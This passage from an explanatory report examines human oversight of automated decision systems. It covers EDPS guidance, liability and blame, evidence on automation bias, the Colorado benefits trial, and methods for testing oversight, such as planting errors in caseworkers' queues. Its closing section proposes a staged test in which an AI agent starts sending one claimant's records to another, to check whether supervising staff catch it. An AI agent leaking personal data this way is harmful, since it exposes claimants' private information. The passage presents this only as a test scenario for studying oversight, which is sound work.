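*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists false assumptions behind many oversight arrangements. It was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The document is not a legal interpretation, but it defines meaningful oversight, which Green found earlier policies had not done. Under its definition, oversight is meaningful only if the person's involvement improves the quality of decisions, so a job description alone cannot establish that oversight is meaningful.

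Some of the assumptions concern the machine. Many systems cannot recognise unusual cases, but designers may expect a system to meet only the conditions they planned for and to hand any unusual case to a person. The EDPS suggests that a program assessing welfare claims should stop and alert a caseworker when, for example, someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. This would catch the conflicts the designer had anticipated, but the program would still pass a claim containing an unfamiliar kind of error if it detected nothing unusual.

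Other assumptions about the person include that automation leaves human judgement unchanged and that no automated decision occurs if a human supervises. The EDPS gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. That alone does not prove over-reliance, since the tool may often have been right. The EDPS more cautiously advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is acting automatically and to provide oversight to match.

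The EDPS also warns against assuming that operators have real authority to disagree. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so its members could not have protected students even if they had understood all of the system's flaws.

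The last of these assumptions is that people and machines work better together than either does alone. In discussing it, the EDPS repeats Crootof and colleagues' warning about the MABA-MABA trap. The pooled experiments described earlier support the assumption only when people are better than the machine at the task.

### Who takes the blame

People are often blamed for decisions that others had the authority to make. In Elish's "moral crumple zone", described earlier, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Green argues that oversight laws strengthen this pattern by making frontline workers formally responsible for errors that began with the system's design or the decision to buy it.

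The Detroit case fits the description because the police department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, though its leaders had chosen the system. The officers bore some blame, since a more careful investigation might have prevented the arrest. But punishing them would not make the system's matches more accurate, and it could lead the department to treat the problem as solved.

Even before anything goes wrong, the threat of blame also changes how people use advice. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had detected the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

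A radiologist who expects such a jury has a reason to follow the AI both when it gives a warning and when it reports nothing. As in the earlier testing example, suppose a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless test, so the threshold for ordering a test is 1/11, or about 9%. If being sued for ignoring the AI's warning would feel as bad as missing the cancer, a miss after a warning counts as twenty times as bad as a needless test, and the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5%. Patients whose chance of cancer is between 5% and 9% then get tests they do not need. When the AI reports nothing, the radiologist can expect more sympathy for a miss and so has less personal reason to search hard for what the AI overlooked.

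Liability can also lead doctors to ignore good advice. In the chemotherapy experiments described earlier, when an AI recommended an unusual dose, people judged doctors about equally whether they accepted or rejected it. A doctor would therefore have little legal protection for trying an unfamiliar treatment, even if the AI had good grounds for suggesting it. But all of these studies used imaginary cases, and a real jury would hear expert witnesses and deliberate.

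Removing personal responsibility altogether would create a different risk, because a reviewer who could never face consequences might check less. Laux and Ruschemeier include accountability for outcomes among the factors that influence automation bias. A fairer rule would require reviewers to act reasonably given the time and information available, and would hold employers responsible for providing both. A log showing 40 claims approved in ten minutes might then be evidence against the manager who set the quota.

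### The case against requiring a human

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that in many of these laws, lawmakers too readily treat a human in the loop as the safe choice, when adding a person can make decisions worse. Lobel thinks the law should sometimes favour automation, or even require it, if an automated system is more accurate or less biased than the available humans.

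Good evidence supports part of this argument. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with an AI that outperformed them did worse on average than the AI alone. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied made worse predictions when they overrode an algorithm. Mandatory review also costs money and causes delay, and someone waiting for an urgent benefit may suffer more from the delay than from the small chance of an error.

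One reply is that people are owed more than accuracy. Green cites philosophical work arguing that some decisions require ethical judgement about an individual's circumstances, and studies in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. A parent at risk of losing custody of a child might reasonably want someone to listen, even if listening does not make the prediction more accurate. This is a strong argument for giving the parent a hearing, but a much weaker one for having an official approve the machine's output without meeting the parent.

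People also need to be able to contest decisions, but that may not require a human to review every one. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 500 wrong. If a caseworker with the same error rates as the doctor in the earlier override example reviewed them all, the number of errors would rise to 675.

Now suppose the office reviews only appeals. If 250 of the machine's errors are wrongful refusals, one in five of those claimants appeals, and 80% of these appeals succeed, the office corrects 40 errors. If it wrongly grants few appeals, it makes fewer mistakes overall than the office that reviews everything. But 210 people still go without money they are entitled to, and those least able to navigate an appeal are probably over-represented among them. Green objects to relying on a right of review after the decision for this reason.

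A middle course is to require a person only for decisions that harm someone. New Zealand's accident insurer planned to do this by letting its program approve claims but never decline them. A person would decide every claim at risk of refusal, while simple claims could be approved without waiting for one. This approach suits benefits and insurance better than bail or child protection, where a lenient decision can also put someone in danger.

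An agency can sometimes ensure accountability without a human reviewer by making a named senior official answer for choosing the system, measuring its errors and deciding how many staff will handle appeals. In Detroit, that official would have had to explain, whatever the detective did with the system's match, why the police were using a system that was wrong 96% of the time.

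## Proposals to test oversight in the setting where it is used

An official accountable for a system like Detroit's needs to know whether the people checking it catch its errors. Several researchers and regulators argue that before an organisation counts human oversight as a safeguard, it should show that its own staff, using the specific tool under their normal workload, catch enough of the tool's mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct answers.

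### Who should have to prove what

Green wants to replace blanket rules about human oversight with "institutional oversight", which puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants the tool. The agency must first justify using an algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the software or careful the officer. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how trustworthy it is and how much individual discretion the decision needs. An untrustworthy algorithm should have no role in a decision that needs a lot of discretion. A trustworthy one could make routine decisions mostly by itself. For cases in between, people should decide without the algorithm unless rigorous research shows that it helps them.

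If staff will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that they can oversee it. Green would start with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and expose obvious problems, and then test practitioners. The agency could adopt the algorithm only if these experiments suggested that decisions would improve, and it would have to keep monitoring the decisions afterwards. It would also have to publish its case and win approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this last step on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

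Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute in Mannheim, made a narrower proposal while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) asked them to require a test of human oversight for every high-risk use. The simplest test would compare the results of decisions made under human oversight with the results if nobody had intervened. Walter also proposed using the tests to try out giving people feedback on their past decisions. In an experiment Walter co-authored, an explanation and feedback each helped people recognise a biased algorithm, but only feedback improved their decisions.

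Walter presents Green as wanting to abandon human oversight, but Green says simply removing people is not the answer. They disagree more about what a good test result would show. Green thinks it would not be enough to justify using a tool, because effective oversight could make an unjust tool harder to oppose.

Walter has also given two answers to what should happen when oversight fails. In the 2023 policy brief, Walter proposes that the Act limit or prohibit human oversight in such cases. In an article for The Parliament Magazine that calls for randomised trials, Walter argues that a system whose biases people cannot prevent should not go into use in its current form. Choosing between removing the reviewer and removing the machine requires knowing how well each performs alone.

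Articles 14 and 26 of the final Act do not require such a test. Walter wanted to make it part of the conformity assessment, which checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, usually before anyone uses it. A test at that stage could show that people can oversee the software, but not that they do so in a particular understaffed hospital.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is for organisations that already run such systems or are about to. The EDPS wants oversight to fit the context and the level of risk. It suggests that EU institutions measure how often staff detect errors and override the system, limit each person's workload, and periodically test how well staff decide without the system. It also suggests that they plant errors when this will not harm anyone, and review their oversight whenever the system changes.

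The checklist is a self-assessment with no pass mark, and the EDPS states that it is not a formal test of compliance. An institution could measure a very poor error-detection rate and still tick the box for measuring it. But the EDPS says more firmly that systems that need frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until the risks have been addressed.

### A trial with real claims in Colorado

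*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial close to what these proposals call for. In Colorado, adjudicators decide whether people who have lost or left a job qualify for unemployment insurance. They often must send follow-up questions to the worker or the employer, and the trial tested an AI that suggested topics and drafted the questions.

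Eight adjudicators worked on past claims, alternating weeks with and without the AI, and produced 788 drafts. Members of the department's quality team then compared drafts in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. Some comparisons included the AI's unedited drafts or the questions staff had originally sent.

All eight adjudicators found the AI useful. But reviewers saw no clear difference in quality between drafts written with and without it, and the average time saved was four seconds, which could be due to chance.

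A less careful evaluation would have made the AI look much better. When reviewers compared its unedited drafts with the original questions, they preferred the drafts in 54% of comparisons and the originals in 31%. A department with only this result and a satisfaction survey might well have bought the software. But reviewers also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, had more time than usual, or taken more care because they were in a study.

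Magesh and colleagues found no sign of over-reliance. The adjudicators left only 22% of the AI's drafts unchanged, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones. This shows that editing helped on average, but not what share of the AI's serious omissions the adjudicators caught, because an adjudicator can reword several questions without noticing that the most important one is missing.

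### Designing a test for a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office is considering a program that recommends whether to pay or refuse each claim. The program is wrong 2% of the time, and the office plans to have caseworkers review every recommendation.

The office should first decide what the review is for. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do this: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and making better decisions with it than either person or machine could alone. They also offer a template for recording who oversees the system, what those people can see and what they can change. When they applied it to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

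If the goal is to detect errors, the office can begin with closed claims. Two experts establish the right answer to each claim without seeing the program's recommendation or the original decision. The office then randomly assigns the claims to caseworkers working with or without the program, and nobody gets a claim they have handled before. It can also run the program alone on the same claims, which takes no caseworker's time. Where nobody can establish the right answers, as with bail, researchers could adapt the method from the Dane County trial.

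The number of claims depends on how rare the errors are:

claims needed = errors wanted ÷ error rate = 30 ÷ 0.02 = 1,500

This is an average, so a particular set of 1,500 claims might contain 20 errors or 40. The office would need almost 1,900 claims for a 90% chance of seeing at least 30 errors. Suppose the 1,500 claims do contain 30 errors, and the results are as follows.

| | Wrong decisions in 1,500 claims |
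|---|---|
| **Caseworkers alone** | 120 |
| **Program alone** | 30 |
| **Caseworkers reviewing the program** | 27 |

In the last row, the caseworkers caught 18 of the program's 30 errors and missed 12, so their over-reliance was 40%. They also overrode 15 of its 1,470 correct recommendations, so their under-reliance was about 1%.

The program clearly outperforms the caseworkers in this example, but the three errors saved by human review could easily be due to chance. The true share of errors that caseworkers catch could be from about 40% to 75%. Measuring this share to within 10 percentage points would take a sample of about 4,600 claims, containing about 92 errors.

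The office should also count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately. If most of the 18 errors that caseworkers caught were refusals, and most of the 15 they introduced were payments, the review might be worthwhile even though the totals barely differ.

### Planting errors in live work

A test on closed claims, like the written cases in medical experiments, leaves out much of the job. Caseworkers taking it have no queue of people waiting and no phone ringing, so the office also needs to know which errors they catch on an ordinary working day.

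A benefits agency could add fictitious claims to the queue, each with a wrong recommendation modelled on a mistake the program has made. The software would block any resulting payment or letter, so nobody would lose money if a caseworker missed the error. Changing the recommendations on real claims would be riskier. A second person would have to correct each one before it took effect, and some claimants might wait longer for their money.

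Suppose ten caseworkers each review 150 claims a week, and the program makes about 30 errors in those 1,500 claims. Giving each caseworker one fictitious claim a week with a wrong recommendation would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to about 2.6%, so errors would remain nearly as rare as usual. After three weeks, the office would have 30 planted errors.

This also reduces the work for the experts. They already know which planted recommendations are wrong, so they can estimate under-reliance by checking only the claims where caseworkers overrode the program. At the rates in the example, that means checking about 100 claims in three weeks instead of 1,500. Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake that someone has thought of, so the experts should also check a random sample of approved claims. The EDPS gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs.

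The office should repeat the test after several months, once the novelty has worn off, and after any significant update. Detecting a decline would require more planted errors. If caseworkers caught 18 of 30 in January and 12 of 30 in July, the drop could be due to chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 40%, each round would need nearly 100 planted errors, which would take ten weeks. The office could also test caseworkers without the program to see whether their own skills had declined.

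### Why results are hard to compare

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 papers and found that researchers do not agree on how to measure reliance. The benefits office therefore may not be able to save effort by looking up how many errors caseworkers catch elsewhere.

Suppose the caseworkers would have correctly decided, on their own, 24 of the 30 claims on which the program is wrong, but get only 18 right after seeing its recommendations. Ten of the papers use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts every wrong recommendation that a person ends up following, so over-reliance is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Ten others take the approach behind relative self-reliance, which here counts only the 24 claims that the caseworkers would have got right alone. They gave up 6 of those 24 right answers, or 25%.

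The remaining two papers classify results by whether the machine's influence was helpful or harmful, but their labels conflict. If a caseworker starts with a wrong answer and switches to the program's correct one, the traditional view calls this "appropriate reliance", while the third view calls it "beneficial over-reliance". Someone comparing rates of over-reliance could therefore count the same decision as a success in one paper and as over-reliance in the other.

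Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by publishing the underlying counts. The first answer, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations, and anyone with the count for each could calculate whichever measure they preferred. Asking for a first answer may change how people treat the advice, so the office could ask for one on a random subset of claims and compare the results with those from the rest.

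The people and machines tested in the papers also differ from those in real offices. Twenty of the 22 papers used novices, seven simulated the AI, and few followed reliance over time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar gap in oversight research, much of which is either theory or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes reporting results for a specific combination of people and AI, including its reliability, how much human work it requires and its cost. That would help the office find a comparable case, but the office would still need to check its own.

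### Cost and ethics

Testing takes a lot of staff time. If the two experts each spent 20 minutes on every one of the 1,500 closed claims, they would need a total of 1,000 hours, not counting the caseworkers' time. In Colorado, most of the adjudicators came from the pool working on current cases, and the department's backlog limited how many it could spare.

Offices that use the same program could share the cost of the closed-claims test and run only the live test themselves. The amount of testing should also depend on how much harm an error can do. Magesh and colleagues cite a system that Michigan introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment fraud, which falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. A thousand hours of expert time looks small next to that harm, but it is a lot for a charity with five caseworkers. Such a charity might never see enough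 errors to test its staff properly, and would do better not to use the program for decisions that could seriously harm someone.

Planting errors also deceives staff, who may fear that their employer will use a missed error against them. The office can reduce this problem by telling caseworkers that the queue will contain fictitious claims, without saying which ones, and by reporting results for the team instead of individuals. If the office punished caseworkers for missing planted errors, they might protect themselves by overriding more recommendations, which would increase under-reliance.

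### Whether a result lasts

People may check more carefully when they know someone is testing them, as perhaps happened in Colorado. This matters less when comparing caseworkers with and without the program, because both groups know about the test. But the extra care could leave the program with less to improve, and it would probably make the share of errors caught look higher than it normally is. Fictitious claims spread over several months should give a more realistic figure, since few people can keep up the extra care for that long.

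A supplier may also replace the program before the study ends. One way to address this is to test how people respond to advice at a range of accuracy levels. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits difficult questions about food benefits for imaginary clients. Some worked alone, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which language-model suggestions to show, setting their overall accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%.

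| Accuracy of suggestions | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

If an organisation's chatbot is already 90% accurate, a better one might help its caseworkers only slightly unless they also learn to follow more of its correct suggestions. In the study, caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (r = 0.04). Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut caseworkers' accuracy from 75% to about 30%.

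These results will stay useful for longer than those from a test of one chatbot, but they cannot cover every update. A new version may make fewer mistakes but also different ones, which may be harder to spot. The benefits office would still need to plant some of these new mistakes after a major change. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the EDPS checklist, recommends that buyers use their contracts to settle how suppliers will handle updates and what the updates mean for training and oversight.

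A good result in an experiment may not carry over to the office. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, report the experiment with 125 caseworkers and a 14-week pilot of a real chatbot at six Los Angeles organisations. About 65% of the caseworkers with access used it, sending an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week. Use declined over time and varied between sites. Since the experiment put a suggestion beside every question, its gains in accuracy are weak evidence of how much the chatbot helps caseworkers who seldom open it.

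This supports testing each workplace separately, but it also means that a result from one benefits office may not apply to another, or to the same office after half its staff have left. Recording the conditions of each test, for example with Gaube and colleagues' template, would at least help managers judge whether an earlier result is still relevant.

### Testing the supervision of AI agents

Programs that only recommend paying or refusing a claim are comparatively easy to test. An AI agent, which carries out several steps by itself, might search records, write to an employer and update a claimant's file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tests before deployment cannot cover everything such a flexible system might do, and that thorough testing would be too expensive for most organisations. It concludes that agents need human supervision while they work.

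But people can supervise an agent badly too, so the organisation still has to check how well they do it. The benefits office could set up a copy of its system with fictitious claimants, have the agent start sending one person's records to another, and see whether a caseworker stops it in time. If caseworkers miss several obvious failures like this, the office should not rely on them to catch subtler ones. Even a perfect result would show only that caseworkers can stop the failures the office thought to test.
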